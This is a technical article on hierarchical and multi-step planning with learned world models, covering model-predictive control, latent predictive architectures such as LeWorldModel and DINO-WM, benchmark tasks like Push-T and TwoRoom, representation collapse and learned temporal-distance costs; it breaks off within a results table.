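# Hierarchical and multi-step planning in learned world models

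## How a system plans with a learned model of the world

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. For a robot arm, the inputs are the present scene and a proposed movement, and the output is a prediction of the scene after that movement. Researchers train such models on recordings from robots, games and simulators. A planner then tries out many sequences of actions on the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people also apply the term to video generators, learned simulators, and models that produce predictions and actions together. Planning needs the narrower kind, which takes an action as input.

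### The parts of a planner

The *state* of an environment is everything about it that affects what happens next. For a cart on a track, the state is its position and speed. A robot rarely has direct access to the state. Instead, it receives an *observation*, such as a camera image, which may leave out part of the state. For example, a single photograph of a moving cart does not show its speed. An *action* is whatever the system can set at each step, such as a motor command or a small movement of a gripper.

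Many recent planners use two neural networks. An *encoder* compresses an observation into a *latent state*, a list of numbers, and a *predictor* computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is a small example. Its encoder turns a 224 × 224 pixel colour image, about 150,000 numbers, into a latent state of 192 numbers. Its predictor outputs another 192 numbers, which should match the encoder's output for the next image. A single image doesn't show how fast things are moving, so the predictor reads the last three latent states in tasks where the system has to move an object. LeWorldModel is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, meaning that it is trained to predict the next latent state rather than the next image.

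To look further ahead than one step, the planner feeds each prediction back into the predictor. Writing a hat over anything imagined, the chain runs

z₀ = encoder(image), ẑ₁ = predictor(z₀, a₀), ẑ₂ = predictor(ẑ₁, a₁),

and so on. This chain is a *rollout*, and the number of steps in it is the *planning horizon*. Only z₀ comes from a camera. Any error in ẑ₁ goes into the computation of ẑ₂, so errors can build up as the horizon grows.

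The planner also needs a *cost*, a number it tries to minimize. With a goal image, the usual choice is the squared distance ‖ẑ − g‖², where ẑ is the last latent state of the rollout and g is the latent state of the goal image. The cost is zero when the two states are identical. The formula contains no physical quantities, such as the position of a block or gripper, so it measures progress in the physical task only as well as the latent states do. Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical score) uses a *reward* instead, which is a cost with the sign reversed.

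Two other learned components can do part of this work. A *policy* maps the current situation to an action without trying out alternatives. The simplest way to train one is to have it copy recorded demonstrations. A *value function* estimates the total future reward from a given state, or the remaining distance to the goal, so it can account for consequences beyond the planning horizon.

### One planning cycle

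The standard way to combine these parts is *model-predictive control*, or MPC. One cycle goes as follows.

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into latent states.
2. A search procedure proposes a set of action sequences.
3. The predictor rolls each sequence forward to an imagined end state.
4. The cost function gives each end state a score.
5. The system carries out the first action, or the first few, of the sequence with the lowest cost.
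6. The camera supplies a new image, and the cycle starts again from what actually happened.

In practice, the system repeats the second, third and fourth steps many times before it moves. On the block-pushing task Push-T, LeWorldModel's planner samples 300 candidate sequences, keeps the best 30, samples 300 more near those, and continues for up to 30 rounds. One plan can therefore require up to 9,000 rollouts, which finished in under a second in the *LeWorldModel* experiments.

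Planners differ in how many steps they execute before observing again and replanning. In the textbook version that Zhu describes, the controller replans after every action. LeWorldModel's planner executes its whole plan of 25 simulator steps before replanning. The standard planner in *Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of why such planners fail, computes one plan of 30 simulator steps, executes all of it, and never replans.

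For example, a cart on a straight line starts at position 0, and its goal is at position 10. Each action is a push, and the model has learned that a push of size n moves the cart n units. The search generates three plans of two pushes each.

| Plan | Pushes | Predicted positions | Squared distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, then 3 | 2, then 5 | (5 − 10)² = 25 |
| B | 4, then 5 | 4, then 9 | (9 − 10)² = 1 |
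| C | 6, then 6 | 6, then 12 | (12 − 10)² = 4 |

Plan B has the lowest cost, so the system makes its first push, of 4. The wheels slip, and the cart stops at 3 instead of 4. If the system continued with plan B, the next push of 5 would leave the cart at 8, two units short. Under MPC, it drops the rest of the plan and searches again from 3. Suppose the new candidates are (3, 3), (4, 3) and (5, 5), which end at 9, 10 and 13 and cost 1, 0 and 9. The system picks (4, 3), pushes by 4, and measures the cart's position again. The model didn't predict the slip, but replanning kept the error from spreading because each new rollout started from a measured position.

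### What prediction leaves open

The same cart illustrates the difference between three abilities that are easy to confuse: predicting what usually happens next, predicting what would happen after each of several actions, and choosing among those actions.

Suppose the only recording of the cart comes from a driver who always pushes by 4. A model that ignores the action and adds 4 to the position will fit this recording perfectly. It will also predict the same end position, 8, for plans A, B and C, so a planner cannot use its predictions to choose between them. Making the push an input does not help by itself, because the push never varies in the recording and a model cannot learn from it what a different push would do. Zhu formally distinguishes passive models, which predict the next observation from past observations, from action-conditioned models, which also take the action into account.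 *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, states the requirement in causal terms, saying that a useful model must capture how the environment changes when an agent intervenes, not only how observations vary together.

Even if the cart had a perfect action-conditioned model, so that every position in the table was correct, the chosen plan would still depend on the search and the cost. The plan (5, 5) would have ended exactly on the goal, but the search never proposed it, and a better predictor would not have changed that. The cost affects how the proposed plans are ranked. If each push uses fuel and the cost adds the square of each push to the squared distance from the goal, plan A ranks first at 25 + 4 + 9 = 38, ahead of plan B at 1 + 16 + 25 = 42 and plan C at 4 + 36 + 36 = 76, although the predictions are the same as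 before.

The cart needs a scoring rule and a search as well as accurate predictions. It is much less clear whether the same is true of learned systems of realistic size. A policy may learn from the results of a search during training and need no search later. A latent space may be arranged so well that plain distance is an adequate score. A task may be too long for any search over single actions, and the planner then needs a hierarchy in which one level sets intermediate states for another to reach. The central question is how much of a system's ability to choose actions by their consequences comes from accurate predictions, and how much comes from the scoring rule, the search and the hierarchy.

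There is some reason to doubt that planning success depends mostly on how accurately the model predicts. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) used *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for testing these systems, to run LeWorldModel on the Push-T task. They ran 256 trials in each of four settings, which ranged from situations in the training data to scenes with altered colours and shapes. The model's prediction errors in successful and failed trials largely overlapped. They concluded that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the error, cause the failures. A second model showed the same pattern, but the evidence is a correlation from one task and so is not conclusive.

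### Where the approach came from

Kenneth Craik, a British psychologist, proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. In 1981, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described an adaptive network that built and used an internal model of its world. Sutton's Dyna architecture (1990, 1991) combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* treats Dyna as the step that carried Craik's idea into modern reinforcement learning.

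MPC originated separately in industrial process control. Maes and colleagues trace the use of predictive models in decision-making to control theory in the 1960s and 1970s. An earlier account of their platform, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), attributes MPC to a 1978 paper by Jacques Richalet and colleagues. Most early controllers relied on equations or simulators that engineers had worked out by hand.

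The two lines of research came together once neural networks could learn a model from images. In "World Models" (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber compressed video-game frames into latent states, trained a model to predict the next state, and trained a small policy on the result. For one game, they trained the policy entirely inside the model's own predictions. Danijar Hafner and colleagues published PlaNet in 2019. At every decision, it searched over action sequences in latent space instead of using a policy. This is the MPC cycle described above, but PlaNet scored its rollouts with a learned prediction of reward rather than a goal image.

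### The tasks that recur in experiments

Most of the evidence on these planners comes from a few simulated tasks and one large collection of robot recordings. The table gives the thresholds for Push-T, Cube and Reacher that Hara and Suzuki (2026) list in *Supervise What Decides Success*.

| Task | What happens in it | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | A dot moves between two rooms through the only door | The dot reaches the target position |
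| Push-T | A disk pushes a T-shaped block across a flat canvas | Combined position error of disk and block below 20 units, and block angle within 20° |
| OGBench Cube | A simulated arm picks up a cube and puts it down elsewhere | Cube within 4 cm of its goal position |
| Reacher | A two-joint arm moves in a plane | Every joint within 0.05 radians (about 3°) of its goal angle |
| AntMaze | A simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze | The robot's body comes within a set distance of the target |
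| Meta-World | A simulated arm does tabletop jobs, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button | A separate test for each job, usually an object within a set distance of its target |
| DROID | People steer real robot arms in homes, offices and laboratories | None of its own, since it is a set of recordings |

Each task tests a different part of the planner. In TwoRoom, two points on opposite sides of the wall can be close together in space but far apart in travel time. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses this task to check whether a planner's score reflects the length of the detour. In AntMaze, the planner has to control walking as well as find a route, so it must coordinate eight joints while working towards a distant target. Reacher requires the arm to match the goal's joint angles. A two-joint arm can usually put its fingertip on the same point with the elbow bent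 either way, but only one of those poses matches the goal.

Push-T appears most often, and its success criterion is easy to misread. On a canvas of 512 by 512 units, the square root of the sum of the disk's and the block's squared position errors must be below 20. If the disk ends 16 units from its goal, for example, the block must be less than 12 units from its goal. A planner can therefore put the block exactly in place and still fail because the disk is 20 or more units from its goal. *Search or Scoring?* reports a second success rate that ignores the disk, and *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) also measures how much of the target shape the block covers at the end.

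In trials on TwoRoom, Push-T, Cube or Reacher, the evaluator commonly picks a moment in a recorded run as the start, takes the image from 25 steps later as the goal, and gives the planner 50 steps to reach it. Maes and colleagues point out that this guarantees the goal is reachable, so a failure must come from the model or the planner. A planner that executes 25 steps at a time, as LeWorldModel's does, can plan only twice per trial, which gives it one chance to correct itself.

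This format makes many trials easy. Man, Chen and Guo (2026), in *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models*, built 256 Push-T trials at each of three distances and removed those that met the success criterion before the planner acted. This left 126 trials with goals 25 steps away, 209 at 50 steps and 240 at 75 steps, so about half of the 25-step trials had started out solved. A high success rate at that distance is weak evidence of planning unless the evaluator removes these trials. TwoRoom trials can be easy too, because the recorded runs in LeWorldModel's dataset average 92 steps, so a goal 25 steps ahead can lie on the same side of the wall as the start.

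Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because papers define success differently and can use different versions of the same environment. Hara and Suzuki count a trial as a success if the criterion holds at any moment within the budget, whereas *stable-worldmodel-v1* checks for success at the end of the episode. The same paper found that two research groups had written their own versions of TwoRoom, which differed by 81 deletions, 86 additions and 18 updates. Comparisons within one paper, where every planner is tested on the same trials, are more reliable than comparisons across papers.

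DROID provides training data but no test, so researchers who use it must design their own. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained its model on about 130 hours of robot recordings from DROID and a similar collection, RoboSet. It then gave a real robot arm one image of the desired result and counted how often the arm moved a cup or a box to the right place, over 50 trials for each object. Real trials like these are slow and few. With 50 trials, a measured success rate of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, while a simulator can run thousands of trials on the same model.

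## Training a model to predict the results of actions

Researchers usually train these models on existing recordings, so everything a model learns about an action comes from cases where someone chose to take it. The reasons behind those choices affect what the model can learn.

### Recordings in which the action follows from the situation

In the earlier cart example, the driver always pushed by 4, so the model could not learn what other pushes do. Varying the push doesn't help if the driver calculates it from the cart's position. Suppose the driver always covers half the remaining distance to 10. From position x, the push is (10 − x)/2, and the next position is x + (10 − x)/2 = 5 + x/2. A model that uses only the position and outputs 5 + x/2 makes no errors on these recordings. But for a push of 2 from position 0, it still outputs 5, although the cart would stop at 2. A model that adds the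 push to the position also makes no errors on the recordings, so the training loss can't distinguish the two models. Distinguishing them requires a separate test of whether a model's predictions depend on the action.

A model that takes the action as input can still learn the wrong effect if a hidden factor influences both the action and its result. Suppose an operator pushes 100 boxes across a table. Half are heavy and half are light, but they look the same on camera. The operator knows the weights and usually pushes hard only on the heavy boxes. A box falls off the table if it is light and pushed hard, and otherwise stays on.

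| | Hard pushes | Falls after a hard push | Gentle pushes | Falls after a gentle push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 heavy boxes | 45 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 light boxes | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0 |

In the recordings, 5 of the 50 hard pushes end in a fall, so P(fall | hard push) = 10%. This is a correct *observation* of how often boxes fall when this operator pushes hard. A planner needs the result of an *intervention*, which is how often a box would fall if the planner pushed hard without knowing its weight. In causal notation, this is P(fall | do(hard push)), and here it equals ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 50%, because half the boxes are light. More recordings of the same operator would make the 10% more precise but would not bring it closer to 50%. Adding each box's weight to the state would fix the estimate, and so would recordings in which the operator chose pushes at random.

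*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a related error, called self-delusion, that arises when a system acts on its own predictions. In its example, a sequence model learns to continue records of actions and observations from an expert who opens one of two boxes. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the expert knows which is which. The expert always finds the prize, so the model learns that P(prize | open) = 1 for either box. The system then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability, P(prize | do(open)), is ½. This happens because the system in effect treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is.

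They distinguish this error from ordinary confounding in observational data. The model describes the expert correctly, and the error occurs only when the system conditions on its own action as though the expert had chosen it. Correcting the error requires knowing the causal structure, in this case that the prize's location determined the expert's choice. The error is smaller when observations reveal the hidden factor. This gives some protection to robots that work from images, although a camera rarely shows weight or friction.

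Recordings can also leave out important actions. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* with PLDM, a latent world model that plans by search. In their two-room task, PLDM reached 79.6 per cent of goals after training on good recordings, but 34.4 per cent when no recording showed the agent going through the door. Four of the five policy-learning methods they tested did better than PLDM with the good recordings (86 to 96 per cent) but worse without door crossings (8 to 26 per cent). The fifth, HILP, scored 100 per cent on both datasets without any search. It learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between states. Of the six methods, however, only PLDM solved the task in mazes with layouts absent from the training data.

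### Predicting images, latent states or value

The most direct prediction target is the next camera image, but generating images is slow and a planner needs many predictions for each decision. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) compares Cosmos, a video generator, with V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts latent states, on a real robot arm. Cosmos was pretrained on 20 million hours of video and then fine-tuned on DROID. Both systems chose actions with the cross-entropy method (CEM), the repeated sampling method that LeWorldModel's planner also uses. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action with 80 samples per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800. Each task had ten trials. V-JEPA 2-AC picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere in 80 per cent of trials, while Cosmos never did. Both grasped a box in 20 per cent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction target, because the models had different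 pretraining and Cosmos used a tenth as many samples.

Yann LeCun proposed the JEPA, the architecture behind LeWorldModel, in 2022. In general, it learns to predict the latent state of one part of the data from that of another. In a world model, the two parts are the current frame and the next one, and the action is an extra input. The basic loss for one step is

L₁ = ‖P(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²,

where P is the predictor and z_t and z_{t+1} are the encoder's outputs for two successive images. This is *teacher forcing*: during training, the predictor always starts from a real encoded image, however wrong its previous prediction was. In planning, the predictor has to start from its own outputs. A *rollout loss* prepares it for this by comparing a chain of k predictions with the real result:

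L_k = ‖P(ẑ_{t+k−1}, a_{t+k−1}) − z_{t+k}‖².

Here ẑ_{t+k−1} is the model's own prediction from the previous step. Training usually adds this loss to L₁ instead of replacing it.

Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, derive a bound that shows why this can help. Let δ be the largest one-step error from a real latent state, and let Λ be the largest factor by which the predictor can magnify a difference between two input states. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most Λ and adds at most δ. For a predictor that reads one latent state at a time, the error after H steps is therefore at most

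δ(1 + Λ + Λ² + … + Λ^{H−1}).

With δ = 0.1 and five steps, the bound is 0.5 if Λ = 1 and about 1.3 if Λ = 1.5. If Λ = 0.5, it stays below 0.2 however long the rollout is. Terver and colleagues argue that rollout training lowers Λ but raises δ, so the model handles its own errors better but is slightly less accurate on real inputs. In their experiments, adding a two-step loss improved planning. Training on rollouts longer than two steps reduced success in simulators, but six steps worked best on DROID.

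Minimizing squared error can also give poor predictions when the same action can have different results. If the same push might slide a block left or right, the prediction with the lowest average error lies between the two resulting positions, where the block may never go. Terver and colleagues note that their test environments are deterministic, so their results provide little evidence about this problem.

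A model can also learn to predict value instead of the next state. Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, train theirs on how many steps remain before a recording reaches a chosen goal. With a reward of −1 for every step before arrival, discounted by a factor γ per step, a state d steps from the goal has the return

R = −(1 + γ + … + γ^{d−1}) = −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, states one, two and three steps away have returns of −1, −1.9 and −2.71. The loss is (V(ẑ, g) − R)², where V is a learned value function, and training adjusts the encoder, predictor and value function together. The loss does not require ẑ to match the encoding of the next image, so different scenes at the same distance from the goal can share a latent state. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, likewise trains its model to predict rewards, values and a policy.

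VPFlow did well on OGBench, a collection of simulated movement and manipulation tasks. On 17 datasets that give direct access to the state, its average success rate was 63.2 per cent, against 32.9 for the best policy-learning method in the comparison. On 13 image-based datasets, the rates were 37.6 and 27.5 per cent. The value target accounts for only part of VPFlow's performance. Over all 30 datasets, VPFlow averaged 52.1 per cent with its own search, 28.0 with no search and 10.0 with CEM over raw actions.

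### Collapse

A latent prediction loss has a trivial solution. If the encoder outputs zero for every image, the predictor can also output zero, and the loss is zero on any recording. The goal image also encodes to zero, so every plan gets the same score and the search cannot rank them. This failure is called *representation collapse*. It cannot happen in this form when the model predicts the next image itself, because training cannot change the image.

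Hu and Xu replaced VPFlow's value loss with a latent prediction loss and left the rest of the system unchanged. Across four datasets, the latent prediction error fell by between one and eight orders of magnitude, but success improved on none of them. On visual-cube-single, an image-based task of moving one cube, success fell from 79.2 per cent to 0. Hu and Xu conclude that planning needs accurate values more than accurate state predictions. But their architecture had no anti-collapse term, and they attribute the zero to collapse. The experiment therefore shows that a model with a tiny latent error can still be useless for planning, but not that value is a better target than latent states with proper protection against collapse. LeWorldModel and PLDM, which have such protection, scored zero on 12 of the 13 image-based datasets, but they also search over raw actions, which hurt VPFlow too.

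*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) describes the same effect in LeWorldModel. With its anti-collapse term removed, the five-step prediction error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 0.000002, but success also fell on all four tasks: from 92 to 2 per cent, 88 to 40, 55.6 to 18, and 74 to 48. Most of these figures come from a single run of 50 episodes. The remaining success rates of 40 and 48 per cent may partly reflect trials that needed little or no planning, like the Push-T trials that started out solved.

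One remedy is to use an encoder pretrained on other images and keep its weights fixed. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, used DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and trained only the predictor and the layers that read in the actions. Training cannot move the targets, so they cannot collapse, but it also cannot add anything the encoder leaves out. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) examines a frozen-encoder model whose rollouts left the scene almost still, moved objects in sudden jumps and lost the robot arm. The main cause was sparse supervision, since training checked only about five frames in each 275-frame demonstration, and only in latent space. The researchers repaired the model without unfreezing the encoder. They also found that pixel error rewarded the failure, which makes sense because most pixels hardly change between frames.

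The alternative is to train the encoder as well and penalize collapse directly. LeWorldModel does this with SIGReg, a term that pushes the latent states in each training batch towards a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Its full loss is L₁ + λ·SIGReg, with λ = 0.1. SIGReg projects the latent states onto 1,024 random directions, which turns each state into a single number per direction. For each direction it then computes

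T = ∫ w(t) |φ(t) − φ₀(t)|² dt,

and averages T over the directions. The function φ(t) is the average of e^{ith} over the projected numbers h, φ₀(t) is the same function for a standard Gaussian, and w(t) is a weight. If every image has the same latent state, the projected numbers have no spread and the penalty is large. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution that is standard Gaussian in every direction is also standard Gaussian as a whole. PLDM uses an older penalty that applies when any coordinate's standard deviation falls below 1 or when coordinates vary together.

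PLDM also uses *inverse dynamics*, in which a small network f predicts the action from two successive latent states, with loss ‖f(z_t, z_{t+1}) − a_t‖². A constant encoder does poorly on this loss when actions vary, because its outputs contain no information about the action. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) reports that two versions of this loss gave perfect success with all three controllers tested on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. However, the loss only preserves information that helps identify the action. In Push-T, the disk's movement may be enough to identify the action, so the loss may not preserve information about the block.

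Latent states can also be well spread out and still omit what a planner needs. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) calls this "physical representation laziness" and finds that extra training on physical quantities improves both prediction and planning. LeWorldModel shows signs of it. When Maes and colleagues trained small networks to estimate physical quantities from latent states in the Cube task, the correlation between estimated and true gripper rotation was 0.92 with DINO-WM, 0.21 with LeWorldModel and 0.12 with PLDM. The omission may matter little on Cube, where success depends only on the cube's position, but it could matter more in a task that requires a particular grip. A model may also encode the right quantities but give them too little weight in the planning cost. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters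 for Planning with JEPA World Models*, used a method called SCALE to change the geometry of the latent space and improved on LeWorldModel's success in both manipulation and navigation.

### Four training recipes

| Model | Training data | Encoder | Loss | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Recordings from six simulated environments | DINOv2, frozen | Teacher forcing | 45% average improvement over earlier models on its hardest tasks |
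| PLDM | 3 million steps for the two-room test, plus maze recordings | Trained with the predictor | Error summed over a rollout, spread penalties, inverse dynamics | 79.6% success in two rooms |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Under 62 hours of DROID video with arm positions | V-JEPA 2, frozen | Teacher forcing plus a two-step rollout loss | On real arms, 80% success moving a cup and 65% moving a box |
| LeWorldModel | 10,000 to 20,000 episodes per task | Trained with the predictor | Teacher forcing plus SIGReg | 18% higher success than PLDM on Push-T |

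Of the four, only V-JEPA 2-AC has results on real robots here. Its training clips included failures as well as successes, and the test arms were in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID. Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in 15 per cent of trials with the cup and 10 per cent with the box. In the pick-and-place trials, however, the planner also received two intermediate goal images, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and switched between goals at fixed times. People had therefore already split the task into stages, and the planner only had to complete each one. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer the directions of movement from the image.

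LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It beat DINO-WM on Push-T and Reacher but did slightly worse on Cube. In TwoRoom, it did worse than both DINO-WM and PLDM. Maes and colleagues suggest that forcing the latent states of such a simple environment to follow a high-dimensional Gaussian may distort the latent space. The dot's position was as easy to recover from LeWorldModel's latent states as from PLDM's, so missing information doesn't explain the worse performance.

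The comparison with PLDM needs some caution. Sobal and colleagues had tuned PLDM's loss weights for each environment and dataset, but Maes and colleagues tuned them on Push-T and kept them fixed for the other tasks. Their best setting also gave the inverse dynamics loss a weight of zero, which removed one of PLDM's original protections against collapse.

### Which choices affected planning success

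Terver and colleagues give better evidence about individual choices because they started from DINO-WM and changed one component at a time. Models with DINO image encoders planned better than those with V-JEPA video encoders. They think this is because DINO features separate objects more sharply, which makes it easier for the predictor to learn how each one moves. Giving the model the robot's own position readings also helped consistently. Without them, the arm in Meta-World reached the goal area and then oscillated around the goal. Models given two successive frames did much better than models given one, and the best number was three in simulators and five on DROID.

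Larger encoders and deeper predictors improved results on DROID but not in simulators. The simulated tasks may be too simple to need the extra capacity, and a larger latent space may also be harder to search.

The model combining the best choices had a success rate of 78.8 per cent on Wall, a navigation task, compared with 64.1 per cent for DINO-WM. On Push-T, it reached 70.2 per cent, compared with 66.0 for DINO-WM, a small gain relative to the reported variation between runs. On DROID, the new model scored 48.2, compared with 42.9 for a retrained V-JEPA 2-AC and 39.4 for DINO-WM. This score measures how closely the planned actions match the human operator's, not how often a robot succeeds. V-JEPA 2-AC did slightly better than the new model on a simulated object-placing task, at 33.1 per cent compared with 30.7.

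Terver and colleagues retrained V-JEPA 2-AC because they found a bug in the code behind its published results. Its rollout loss compared the second prediction with a frame one step too early, so the model learned to repeat its previous prediction instead of predicting the next frame. The published model scored much lower on DROID than the corrected one. Yet its rollouts looked about as good as the corrected model's when converted back into images. It also appeared to pass a simple test of whether it predicted different results for lifting an arm with its gripper open or closed around a cup.

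## Scoring imagined futures and choosing how far ahead to look

DINO-WM, PLDM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel all use some form of latent distance to a goal image as their cost. A person can therefore specify a new task with a picture of the desired result instead of writing a reward. You, Tao and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* that large objects such as the robot's arm dominate a pixel-by-pixel comparison, though it would be just as convenient.

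These costs all rely on the assumption that the goal is easier to reach from states closer to it in latent space. That can be false even when the latent states are perfect. Suppose a latent state is just the position of a dot in an area divided by a wall 10 units thick. The dot touches one side of the wall, its goal is directly opposite on the other side, and the only door is 40 units further along. The dot has to travel 90 units: 40 to the door, 10 through it and 40 back. The squared distance to the goal is 100 at the start, 1,700 at the entrance to the door and 1,600 at its exit, and it doesn't fall below 100 until the last 10 units. A planner whose rollouts cover less than 80 units will therefore never find a plan that scores better than staying put. Longer rollouts would solve the problem, as would a cost that measures the length of the remaining route, which would start at 90 and fall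 with every unit travelled.

### How latent distance fails on TwoRoom

In August 2026, Singh, an independent researcher, rebuilt LeWorldModel and tested it on TwoRoom. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reports that the material published with the model describes two different tests. The first puts the goal 25 steps after the start and allows 50 steps to reach it, while the second puts it 100 steps after the start and allows 150. With the weights that Maes and colleagues released, the model reached 84 per cent of goals in the first test and 14 per cent in the second.

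Singh compared these weights with two models from the reproduction. The earlier model received only one of every five actions during training, and the corrected model received all of them. The table gives each model's one-step prediction error as a fraction of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

| Model | One-step error | Success, goals 25 steps ahead | Success, goals 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
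| Earlier reproduction | 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| Original weights | 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
| Corrected reproduction | 0.116 | 94% | 26% |

The more accurate models succeeded more often on near goals, but the least accurate model did by far the best on far goals. When Singh cut the far trials to 50 steps, the two more accurate models finished an average of 116.6 and 122.5 units from the goal, farther than the 111.1 units for random actions. The comparison between the models is confounded because the least accurate one reads one frame at a time, while the other two read three.

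A follow-up, Singh's *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), attributes the failures on far goals to the cost function. Singh encoded images of recorded positions with the corrected model and compared true distance with latent distance for 7,140 pairs of positions.

| True distance (units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
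| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance rises with true distance for about the first 40 units, flattens, and falls slightly beyond 120. On average, a state 200 units from the goal therefore scores better than one 110 units away. The original weights show the same flattening. Across four models, success on far goals rose with the rank correlation between latent and true distance. The correlations were 0.87, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.42, and the corresponding success rates were 80, 66, 26 and 14 per cent.

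The latent states do contain the dot's position, which a linear formula fitted to the corrected model's states recovered with an average error of 1.7 units. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* why the position affects the cost so little. In LeWorldModel, the directions of latent space that give the dot's position account for less than 1 per cent of the squared latent distance. The planner reached 90.8 per cent of goals when they measured distance along those directions alone, and 1.7 per cent with all the other directions.

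You et al. suggest that the flattening occurs because latent states lie near a curved surface. On a wire bent into an almost closed circle of radius 1, two points separated by a length s of wire are 2 sin(s/2) apart in a straight line. This straight-line distance is close to s when s is small, but it levels off as s approaches half the circle and then shrinks as s keeps growing. On TwoRoom, they found that latent distance ranked positions well only within about 12 pixels of the goal. Farther away, some regions had a much lower cost than their surroundings, and in every failed trial the dot got stuck in one place.

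Walls seem to matter less here than the flattening. In Li and colleagues' tests with distant goals, planning with plain latent distance succeeded in 4 per cent of trials across the wall and only 10 per cent within one room. Singh preregistered a test of the wall's effect, using 110 pairs of trials matched for distance. The earlier reproduction reached 79 per cent of goals in the same room and 40 per cent across the wall. The gap disappeared in the corrected model, which reached 15 per cent in the same room and 21 per cent across the wall, although rates this low could hide a real difference.

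### Costs that estimate the number of steps

A planner can replace its cost function while keeping the same model and search method. One replacement is a *learned temporal-distance cost*, which estimates how many steps separate two states.

1. Take two frames from the same recording, at steps i and j.
2. Encode both with the existing encoder, whose weights stay fixed.
3. Train a small network m so that m(zᵢ, zⱼ) is close to |i − j|.
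4. During planning, score each imagined end state ẑ by m(ẑ, g), where g is the latent state of the goal image.

The labels require no rewards or measured positions. If a recording shows the dot going through the door and reaching the opposite side of the wall 40 steps later, the pair gets the label 40, however close the two points are in space. But because the label counts the steps the dot actually took, it overstates the distance when the dot wanders.

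Singh applied this cost to the corrected model without retraining the encoder or predictor. Success on goals 100 steps ahead rose from 26 to 98 per cent, and was still 92 per cent when the planner had 50 steps instead of 150. Singh also tried a simpler cost, which recovers the dot's position with a linear formula and measures the straight-line distance to the goal, and it reached 88 per cent. The temporal cost estimated straight-line distance less accurately but accounted for the wall better. Its values were 24 per cent higher for pairs on opposite sides of the wall than for pairs the same distance apart in the same room, while plain latent distance was 4 per cent lower.

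The order reversed on the original weights, where plain latent distance reached 14 per cent of far goals, the temporal cost 34 per cent and the position cost 70 per cent. Singh's explanation is that the network learned from encoded camera images but had to score imagined states, and the original predictor's imagined states drift further from real ones. A version of the network trained only on real frames had an average error of 10.4 steps on real pairs and 18.0 steps when one state was imagined. For the corrected model, the errors were 12.5 and 12.9 steps.

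Training on imagined states as well brought the errors on the original weights to 7.4 and 8.2 steps, yet the 34 per cent comes from this improved version. Average error therefore can't fully explain that result. A search over thousands of candidates may find the few imagined states for which the network's estimate is far too low. Singh tested these replacement costs in only one environment, with one training seed per model and 50 trials per success rate, so the exact percentages are provisional.

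Li and colleagues tested the same idea more rigorously, using three training seeds and 100 trials for each. LeWorldModel's success on distant TwoRoom goals rose from 7.0 to 96.7 per cent, with all test recordings excluded from the cost's training data. PLDM's rose from 32.7 to 84.0 per cent. Success fell to zero when they shuffled the time labels before training, so the gain depends on the labels and not just on adding another network.

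In their experiments, success also depended on what the training pairs covered. The success rate was 36.7 per cent when pairs were at most 50 steps apart and 97.5 per cent when they spanned whole recordings. One model failed every trial when the data had few examples of passing through the door, and succeeded in every trial when the data had enough. The cost function transferred partly to rooms where the door was moved along the wall, but failed when the wall ran in a different direction.

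You et al. link the latent states of recorded frames to their nearest neighbours and use the length of the shortest path through these links as the cost, which requires no network training. The path follows the curved surface on which the states lie instead of cutting across it. They tested the cost on 300 start-goal pairs at each distance. The table gives results for the farthest goals, 75 steps ahead in TwoRoom and 100 in the other tasks.

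| Task | Plain latent distance | Shortest path through recorded states |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 27% | 95% |
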